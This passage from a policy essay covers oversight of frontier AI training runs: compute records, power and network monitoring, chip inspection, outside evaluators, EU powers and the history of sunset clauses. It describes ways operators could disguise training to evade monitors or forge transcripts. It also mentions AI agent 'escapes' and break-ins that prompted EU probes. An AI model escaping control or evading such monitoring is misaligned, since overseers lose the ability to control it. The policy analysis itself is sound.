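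The records are easy to get because providers already log how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips connect, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable now. It also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total neared a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

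However, Google, Meta and xAI train in their own data centres rather than through a provider. A customer that wanted to avoid attention could also divide its work among several providers, so that each would record only a modest client. A central office could add these records together only if the providers had established who really owned each customer.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 16, 2026 is the nearest thing to an official customer check, but it applies to foreign customers. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to give companies based in China or certain other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier,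 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies already selling access above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, but it doesn't apply to an American developer renting chips in America.

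It may not survive a lawsuit either, because it is unclear whether remote use counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing time did not count as an export, and that the department had backed a bill to extend its authority. An overseer that wanted reports on domestic cloud customers should openly ask Congress for the power to require them.

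### Declarations before a run

Chip and customer records can show that somebody is using 50,000 chips, but only the developer can say what for. A useful declaration from the developer would state how much computing it plans to use, the sites, the dates, and when it will pause to test the unfinished model. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. American federal law has required nothing similar since Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

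Developers could lie in their declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A declaration is still useful because it gives the overseer something to disprove. It is much easier to prove that a company used twice as many chips as it declared than to prove that its model is dangerous.

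### Power and network data

The power drawn by a large training run rises and falls about once a second, because the chips compute together and then use less power while they exchange results. Serving a model to users produces no such steady pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern in the power supply to a whole data centre. In their simulations, two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows.

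They then simulated eight ways of hiding. Over a full day of monitoring, the most effective one escaped detection in 13 percent of runs. In small training experiments, it also required about two to almost four times as much computing to reach the same result, which would be a serious disadvantage in a race.

False alarms matter as much as missed runs, because each one takes up an inspector's time. If 1 percent of five-minute windows set off a false alarm, every site would have almost three a day. Kimpson and colleagues also judged a day's readings together at an error rate of 0.1 percent, which would reduce this to about one every three years. But these numbers come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and they warn that other equipment with a similar cycle would set off the detector too.

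In a later experiment, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used 23.4 hours of real measurements of the current that GPU hardware drew. A program learned the pattern of permitted, declared work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 1,000 chips would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so an inspector should be present when the operator makes it.

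In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had yet measured false alarms in detecting training from power use. Work since then partly fills that gap, but it also suggests that older results may overstate how well detection works against operators who disguise their workloads. Those results came from cooperative data centres, where classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. In a 2026 experiment by Rahman and Tajdari, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads once the operator disguised them.

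Power meters would probably be most useful for enforcing a stop order. After halting a run, an overseer would want to check whether the site was still training anything, and a meter could help with that without exposing company secrets. Reinforcement learning might be harder to recognise than pretraining because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which resembles serving users.

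*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of network traffic to go with the power data. Equipment at the data centre's link to the outside world would compute a timestamped hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The operator would keep the traffic itself, and the overseer would hold only the hashes, which would be useless to a thief. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes.

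### Shavit's inspection scheme

An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips what they computed last month. Shavit's five-step scheme would make the chips store evidence of what they compute.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, which the developer can't alter without tampering with the hardware.
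2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals. It gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They visit the data centre, or the developer ships the chips to a neutral site.
4. The inspectors confirm each serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
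5. The developer proves that each hash came from a run it has declared. On a sealed set of computers that both sides trust, it repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the stored copies. The same computers then check whether the run obeyed the rules.

Inspectors would need to sample surprisingly few chips. Let q be the share of a developer's chips that worked on the forbidden part of a run, and r the chance that such a chip recorded it at least once. A randomly chosen chip exposes the run with probability q × r, so the number of chips s that inspectors must sample to catch it with probability p is:

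s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q × r)

Suppose the law forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s continues a run to twice that limit. Finishing the forbidden half within 30 days would take at least 3,900 chips running at full theoretical speed, or 3.9 percent of its stock. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, the chance that a chip used for the forbidden half recorded it at least once (r) is about 95 percent. Inspectors would then have to sample 62 chips that month for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. If the developer had a million chips, the same run could occupy a smaller share of them, and inspectors would have to sample about 630. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so even that would take only eight people.

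He estimated that the whole world would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. He assumed there would be ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

These figures are for catching a developer up to 30 days after it finishes a training run, and the run itself may take less than 30 days. To catch a run in time to stop it, Shavit suggests sampling continuously and looking for runs that have reached a fraction of the limit, which requires more inspections.

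The harder problem is proving that a transcript is genuine. A dishonest developer could invent one that seems to lead to the recorded weights, and it might spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test. Shavit proposed that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they can't know which moments the chips will record. But he found no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data during training. This gap has become more serious as developers have shifted computing towards reinforcement learning.

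His scheme also can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. No government has adopted it. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters secure enough for regulation, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough.

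### Evaluators and staff inside the companies

People inside a company can learn things that meters don't record, such as whether a safety team objected to a run and was overruled. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company repeated Amodei's comparison with bank examiners.

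METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thought them justified. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The usual formula for training compute needs the number of active parameters, which is an architectural detail, so the evaluators would probably have to measure a run from chip records instead.

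The comparison with bank supervision makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end its access. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined in September to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to METR's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

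Even so, METR has shown that outsiders can do useful work quickly. It published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report within three weeks of the announcement. With one employee each, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks and found the weaknesses described earlier. A public overseer could build on such teams by choosing them itself, giving them a legal right to enter, and rotating them between companies so that they don't grow too close to their hosts.

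Staff reports cost the least and are the hardest for a developer to plan around. Many employees work on a frontier run, and one of them might notice that a test result is missing from the declaration. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, but a technician at a data centre may not be covered. The European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. METR has proposed that developers let outside evaluators interview staff in private, which would help employees who have doubts but would never file a complaint.

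Secrecy inside a company limits this monitoring. A developer could keep most of its workers from understanding the whole of what they were building, as the Manhattan Project did. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to stay quiet.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The Commission has the strongest legal right to examine frontier models. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In late August it sent its first binding requests for information. Some covered security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

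If a company's answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to demand the source code, the weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. In urgent cases, they can also keep a model off the market while they investigate, if there is initial evidence of a breach. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

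But these powers apply to models, and only weakly to training runs. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The article predicts that this broad reading will end up in court.

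Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January over the summer's break-ins, which it might treat as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could gain some oversight of unreleased models, though probably only after something had gone wrong. An American statute could avoid this difficulty by covering a model from the start of its training.

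### One database or several

A single office could copy all this information into one database, or leave it with its present holders and ask for it when needed. Combining it reveals what separate records miss. For example, a customer that rents 5,000 chips from each of six providers stands out only when someone adds up the figures, and a power reading is of little use without a declaration to compare it with.

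A combined database would also increase the risk of espionage. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, which the agency had gathered in one place. Storing the data in separate places would not guarantee its safety, however. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had entered the networks of several departments, including the Treasury and Commerce, through an update to software they all used.

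Anyone who can read every developer's training plans knows months ahead which company is likely to lead. That knowledge would be valuable to investors and to a president who favours certain companies, as well as to spies. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions. A database of training plans would create many more such suspicions, whatever that investigation finds.

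The best compromise is probably a small central index. The office would hold the chip register, the declarations, and hashes of the companies' detailed records. Companies would keep the records, test results, and weights, and the hashes would reveal any later changes to the records. The office would have to request a file before reading it, but a delay of a few hours is tolerable for a run lasting weeks. A company could also destroy a file and accept the penalty.

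Somebody outside the office should be able to see what its staff look up. European rules, by contrast, let the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal how officials examine a model. That stops the company from learning the test in advance, but it also removes a record of possible abuse. An American law could have a court or an inspector general keep the log instead.

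### What can be removed when the mandate ends

Much of this system is easy to dismantle. Evaluators can return their laptops, and companies can stop filing declarations as soon as the duty to file them ends. Kimpson and colleagues describe power meters that clamp on to the supply cables of existing data centres, so workers could remove them later.

Data is harder to remove. Backups survive, and other agencies may have made copies. Even when a federal agency closes, it legally needs the National Archives' approval to destroy its records. Congress would have to say in advance which files the office should delete and which it should pass on. Keeping only a small index would leave less data to delete or transfer.

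Features built into chips can outlast the office by years. One design described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives each chip a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. If the office that renews the allowances closed, the chips would eventually stop working, which would give every owner a reason to want it kept open. Designers could make the chips run freely once the scheme expired, but an attacker might then try to trigger the release early. Whoever held the keys could also revive the controls long after the mandate ended.

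A two-year office should rely on declarations, clamp-on meters and people, and leave any decision about the chips themselves to permanent law. On the estimate above, secure chip meters would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread, so the office would be installing controls for a successor that Congress had not yet approved. Shavit argues for adding hardware features early, because inspectors may never be able to check chips sold without them. That is sound advice for a permanent system or a treaty, but a two-year office has little use for it.

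## Whether sunset clauses are honoured

A sunset clause works only if legislators renew the power while the danger lasts and drop it afterwards, so neither a high renewal rate nor a lapse is enough to show whether it worked. The answer also depends on what expired, what replaced it, and what legislators knew when they decided.

### What can expire

A legislature can put an end date on a whole law. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the American government, expired on March 3, 1801, the date written into it. A legislature can also put an end date on a single power inside a permanent law, as Congress did with some surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

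An agency can have a closing date too. The Federal Energy Administration, which Congress set up during the oil crisis of the 1970s, was due to close on June 30, 1976. Congress extended it to the end of 1977, then merged it into the new, permanent Department of Energy a few months before that date. Finally, Congress can set an end date for a programme's spending authorisation alone. This kind of expiry has the least effect, because the law that created the programme stays in force.

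These dates could differ for an AI overseer. The power to issue stop orders might lapse while the office stayed open to collect reports, or the office might close and the Commerce Department might collect the reports instead.

When a sunset date arrives, the legislature can renew the power for another term, make it permanent, or let it lapse. It can also revive a lapsed power later. In 1978, for example, the US Congress passed a five-year law providing for independent counsels, outside prosecutors who investigated senior officials. It renewed the law twice, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire again in 1999. A researcher who checked in 1993 would have recorded that the law had ended, so any finding that a power has expired for good is provisional.

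### Reviews of state agencies

The largest count of sunset clause outcomes comes from the American states. Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota have never had one. Under a typical law, a state board expires every four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it. Before the vote, legislative staff or state auditors interview the board's members, read its accounts and complaint files, and recommend what to do.

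Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results from 11 states, mostly for years between 2005 and 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 100% |
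| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All 11 | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for three quarters of the closures, and it reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than other states do. Without Ohio, the share closed falls to 11 percent. Baugus and Bose chose the states to represent different kinds of review, not at random, and Nevada and Oklahoma contributed only one year each. For a body that people care about, one in ten is probably a better guide than one in five.

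Closing a licensing board does not always end its work. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, because it had too few licence holders to pay for itself. Electrologists still needed a licence, and a committee under the Board of Nursing took over from the old board.

Renewal often comes with changes. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, a sample they call nonscientific. Legislators renewed five boards or laws more or less as they were and seven with significant changes, abolished two, and put off one decision. Baugus and Bose conclude that sunset laws work mainly as a bargaining tool. A state legislature, which often meets for only part of the year, can't credibly threaten a whole department's budget over one board's behaviour, but it can threaten to let the board expire. Texas once let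 its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted, and re-created it later. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that a legislator had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless the agency needed that legislator's vote to survive.

A sunset clause would be useful for an AI overseer even if Congress always renewed its mandate, because an office that holds secrets and expects a renewal vote in 18 months has a reason to brief the congressional committees properly.

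Evidence on whether sunset reviews improve government is thinner. Baugus and Bose cite an estimate that Texas saved about $784 million over 27 years from reviews that cost $29 million. They also cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less per person than states without them, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt that associates adoption of a sunset law with a 27 percent rise in output per person within ten years. So large an effect from reviewing state boards is not credible, and Quandt, who wrote the summary, says the effect becomes much smaller when he and Jones exclude states without a close match.

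The same study's finding that the gains tapered off about five years after adoption is more believable. Quandt thinks the first reviews eliminated the weakest agencies and the survivors then learned how to pass. If so, the first review matters most, and an overseer set up for two years would face it almost at once.

### Programmes that outlive their authorisation

Congress often lets a spending authorisation expire but keeps paying for the programme. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress budget estimates, counts these expired authorisations every year. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 that had expired before the 2026 budget year began. CBO could match 512 of them to spending in that year, and those 512 accounted for $494 billion.

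The number of expired authorisations has grown by about a third since 2021, when CBO's *Expired and expiring authorizations of appropriations* (2021) found 1,068. About half of those listed in CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* had expired at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980. Two dozen laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion that Congress spent in fiscal year 2024 on activities with expired authorisations.

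An authorisation of this kind is guidance to the committees that hand out money. House and Senate rules discourage spending without one, but members often waive the rules, and the spending is lawful. These figures are therefore weaker evidence that Congress ignores its own deadlines than people often claim. The CBO also warns that its totals depend on analysts' judgement about which laws to count separately, so they show a broad trend rather than a precise change.

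The figures show that an end date with no automatic consequence has little effect. If all that expired after two years were Congress's authorisation to fund an AI overseer, the office would probably continue as long as the annual spending bill funded it. Adler and Walker (2020) want Congress to return to regular reauthorisation because they think it would strengthen the partnership between legislators and agencies. That may be right, but the benefit depends on legislators treating the date as a real deadline.

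### Security powers and the problem of famous cases

Emergency and security powers are much more like a stop order than a licensing board is, but the evidence on them is mostly case studies. Two of the best known are John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), which compares powers from several countries, and *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams. Neither gives a renewal rate that a designer could apply elsewhere.

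Researchers write about powers that caused controversy, which are not a random sample. A temporary law that expires quietly leaves little to study. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, mentions that every riot act in early America except Connecticut's was temporary and expired after one to three years, which hardly anybody remembers. Routine renewals are just as easy to miss. Gersen also cites Japan's temporary laws to help its textile industry adjust, which lasted 20 years through extensions and re-enactments. The famous cases could therefore make renewal look either more or less common than it is.

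Legislators also put end dates on powers that are already contentious, so a comparison with permanent laws reflects differences between the powers as much as the effect of the dates. A better study could trace a random sample of sunset provisions, which Gersen found in every volume of the federal statutes. The pandemic has added many more. Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe a "rapid proliferation of temporary law" in the United States, from city orders to presidential declarations. Without such a study, the cases below can show how renewals happen, but not how often.

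| Power | First end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act | End of 2005 | 14 made permanent in 2006, 2 renewed until they lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 surveillance (US) | End of 2012 | Renewed repeatedly, lapsed June 2026, collection continuing |
| Assault weapons ban (US) | September 2004 | Expired |
| Independent counsels (US) | 1983 | Renewed, lapsed, revived, expired in 1999 |
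| Coronavirus Act (UK) | March 2022 | Mostly expired on time or early |
| Control orders (UK) | March 2006 | Renewed every year, replaced in 2011 |
| Investigative hearings and preventive arrest (Canada) | Early 2007 | Lapsed in 2007, revived in 2013 |
| Questioning and detention warrants (Australia) | 2006 | Renewed, detention warrants repealed in 2020 |
| Control orders and preventative detention (Australia) | December 2015 | Renewed several times |

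### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Before some of the Act's powers were first due to expire, the House Judiciary Committee held about a dozen hearings on them. But the most important new fact came from the New York Times, which revealed on December 16, 2005 that the National Security Agency had been monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants. A minority of senators blocked the renewal bill the same day.

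The delay lasted less than three months. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 powers permanent in March 2006, with some added safeguards, and set the other two to expire at the end of 2009. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let the FBI demand business records. Congress then extended both several times, along with a power from 2004 to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress passed the four-year extension of May 2011 so close to the deadline that President Obama, who was in France, had a machine in Washington sign it.

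In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, disclosed that the government had been using Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court held in May 2015 that the section did not authorise this. The powers were due to expire a few weeks later, and the Senate missed the deadline to renew them. They lapsed for about a day before Congress restored them and ended the bulk collection.

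R Street, a free-market think tank, credits the sunset clause with opening the debate. This is only partly convincing. Congress had extended the same powers when they came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, although its intelligence committees knew about the phone records, and the public learned of the collection only from Snowden. But the deadline forced the House and Senate to pass something or lose the powers. Without it, the disclosures might have led to hearings and no law.

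The three powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate had not agreed on a text. President Trump threatened to veto a later version, and the bill died. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had already begun. Most of the powers given end dates in 2001 had become permanent at the first opportunity, and the end dates led to only one real reform, after 14 years.

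### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and can search them without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. During the 2024 renewal, a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

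Section 702 was due to expire again in 2026. The House passed an extension to 2029 on April 29, but the Senate rejected a motion to take it up on June 5, 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The power lapsed on June 12.

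The immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute over an appointment, which had little to do with how well the surveillance worked. Republicans and Democrats had been negotiating for months when Trump announced that Bill Pulte would temporarily run the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that this stopped the talks. Democrats would not extend the power while someone they considered unqualified ran the office. Republicans answered that the two matters were separate and that the lapse could cost lives. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, said that well over half the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing came from Section 702.

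The surveillance continued despite the lapse. A special court approves the collection rules each year, and an earlier renewal law lets collection continue until the current approval expires. The court last gave approval in March, so the agencies could continue until March 17, 2027. Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that continued collection was "not a certainty" and expected lawsuits. But in November Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted Congress to act soon, in case companies began to refuse.

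By early December Congress had not restored the power, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Its supporters in Congress were looking for a bill to attach it to, which Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said was the only way to renew it before the year ended. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes pressure to use the annual defence bill before January, when the new Democratic majority would arrive and probably demand reforms. Jim Himes, a senior House Democrat who favours renewal, gave the same reason for hurrying, saying that in the new year "it's going to be a very different 702". Advocacy groups wanted a separate debate and a vote on warrants, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026).

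Both sides understood that whoever holds a majority on the end date decides whether to renew. A two-year AI mandate that began in early 2027 would come up for renewal in early 2029, just as a new president took office. The lapse also shows that an end date can pass with almost no immediate effect. If an AI overseer could approve year-long orders, an order issued just before the mandate ended could bind a developer for most of another year.

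### Powers that did end

In 1994 the House passed the ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines by two votes, with a ten-year limit. Researchers funded by the Justice Department reported in 2004 that any effect on gun violence had been small so far and might be too small to measure reliably, partly because millions of older magazines remained on sale. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September. The evidence was weak enough to justify either extending the ban or letting it expire, but Congress doesn't seem to have based its decision on that evidence.

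The independent counsel law ended after both parties had suffered from it. Lawrence Walsh had investigated Republican officials over secret arms sales to Iran, and Kenneth Starr had investigated President Clinton. In 1999 even Starr told senators not to renew the law. The sunset review worked roughly as its supporters would hope, since legislators drew on two decades of experience with the law. But the need for such prosecutors remained, and the Justice Department wrote its own rules for special counsels, whom the attorney general can appoint and dismiss.

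Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. Most of its powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons was to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. At the first vote, that September, members had 90 minutes to debate and could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. They kept them by 330 to 24. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022.

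This was an easy test, because the emergency had visibly eased and ministers no longer wanted most of the powers. They had also imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that had no end date. Parliament made some of the more convenient changes permanent, such as wider use of video hearings in court. An AI overseer's mandate would be harder to end, because there would be no equivalent of falling case numbers to show that the danger had eased.

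### Britain, Canada and Australia after 2001

Control orders let British ministers restrict where terrorism suspects lived, whom they met and when they went out, without a criminal trial. Opponents in the House of Lords wanted the 2005 law to expire, but the government offered an annual vote instead. Parliament approved the powers every year, usually after a short debate, until a new government replaced them in 2011 with a somewhat milder system. An earlier power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely also had an end date, but Britain's highest court ruled against it in 2004, before that date.

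In Canada, a 2001 law let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism and let police arrest someone to prevent an attack. Both powers were due to expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament extended them. The police had hardly used either power. Parliamentary committees had recommended an extension, but the government lacked a majority in the House of Commons and lost the vote by 159 to 124, so both powers expired. Parliament revived them in 2013, a few days after the Boston Marathon bombing, with a new five-year limit.

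Australia renewed its temporary counter-terrorism powers much more readily. In 2003 Parliament gave the security service power to question and detain people who might have information about terrorism. The power was due to expire after three years, but in 2006 Parliament extended it by ten. The service never used the power to detain, and Parliament repealed it in 2020 while widening the power to question. In 2005 Parliament also allowed control orders and preventative detention, with both powers due to expire after ten years. The government's independent reviewer recommended in 2012 that Parliament abolish preventative detention, which the federal police had never used. Parliament extended it anyway, first to 2018 and then in steps to December 2026.

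McGarrity, Gulati and Williams doubted that Australia's sunset clauses had done much to protect civil liberties, and the later extensions support their view. A ten-year limit is also so long that most of the ministers and legislators who accepted it as a safeguard will have left office before it expires.

### How much legislators learn

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for end dates in 1787, when he defended the clause of the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years. Congress would have to "deliberate upon the propriety" of keeping an army and vote on it in front of its constituents. Each vote would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds the reasoning plausible but not obviously correct. Legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law, and the original law may pass more easily because it is temporary.

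The security cases mostly support his doubt. Legislators held serious hearings in 2005 and fought hard over warrants in 2024. But they spent only an hour and a half on the Coronavirus Act and passed the 2011 extension on the day the powers were due to expire. When new evidence did change a law, it usually came from a journalist, a leaker or a court, and the end date made that evidence harder for legislators to ignore. When the evidence came from an official reviewer, as in Australia, legislators could still vote against it.

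Secrecy makes this worse. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece by a critic of Section 702, describes how the FBI's director told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. At the time, the government had not published a surveillance court ruling that criticised it. Officials had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without recording the searches, so auditors could not check them. Legislators deciding whether to renew an AI overseer would likewise depend on what the overseer chose to tell them about its own mistakes, since test results and stop orders would often be secret.

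*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a more basic reason why evidence matters so little. In its model, renewal depends on the permanent law that would return if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. As a made-up example, suppose federal power over AI training is measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a licence for every run). A new law needs the agreement of a senator who wants 3, a House majority that wants 5 and a president who wants 6, and each prefers whatever is closest to their own position.

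If the permanent law stands at 0, the senator, the House and the president all prefer anything between 0 and 6 to it, so they will renew some version of the overseer even if it has performed badly. If Congress has meanwhile passed a modest permanent law at 4, the senator will block any increase and the House and the president will block any cut, so the overseer's mandate will lapse even if the office has done excellent work.

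Real legislators care about more than one scale, and the Pulte dispute does not fit a one-scale model. But the example suggests why a lapse or a renewal is weak evidence of how well an office performed. It also suggests that Congress will be reluctant to end an AI overseer while no other law covers dangerous training runs.

*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) defends end dates for security powers and considers objections, including that supporters underestimate the dysfunction of Congress. The lapse of June 2026 has strengthened that objection. A deadline does not provide the time or the degree of trust between the parties that deliberation requires.

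### Whether end dates help bad powers to pass

Supporters present a sunset clause as a safeguard, and many scholars also see it as a way to win votes. According to a summary of the book that contains *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013), legislatures pass temporary laws partly to reduce opposition from citizens. Gersen gives an example from the American Civil War. In 1861 South Carolina's legislators compromised on a temporary law that let the government requisition enslaved people's labour, and in 1864 they made the power permanent.

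Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that Congress should usually avoid temporary laws. She doubts that they give legislators better information or more flexibility, and thinks they make planning harder. *Lasting Legislation* also shows how end dates let members of Congress get round budget rules, since an expiring tax cut appears to cost less. By the start of this century, more than a hundred tax provisions had end dates. Her evidence comes largely from taxation, where lobbyists want provisions renewed and follow each renewal closely. AI developers would more likely lobby against renewing a power to stop their training runs, though a leading company might come to favour rules that held back its rivals.

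Gersen accepts that temporary laws have a "potential political dark side" but favours them for newly recognised risks. Legislators who act soon after a shock know little and may overreact, and a second vote lets them correct the mistake. This argument fits AI in 2026 quite well, provided legislators do reconsider the law before renewing it.

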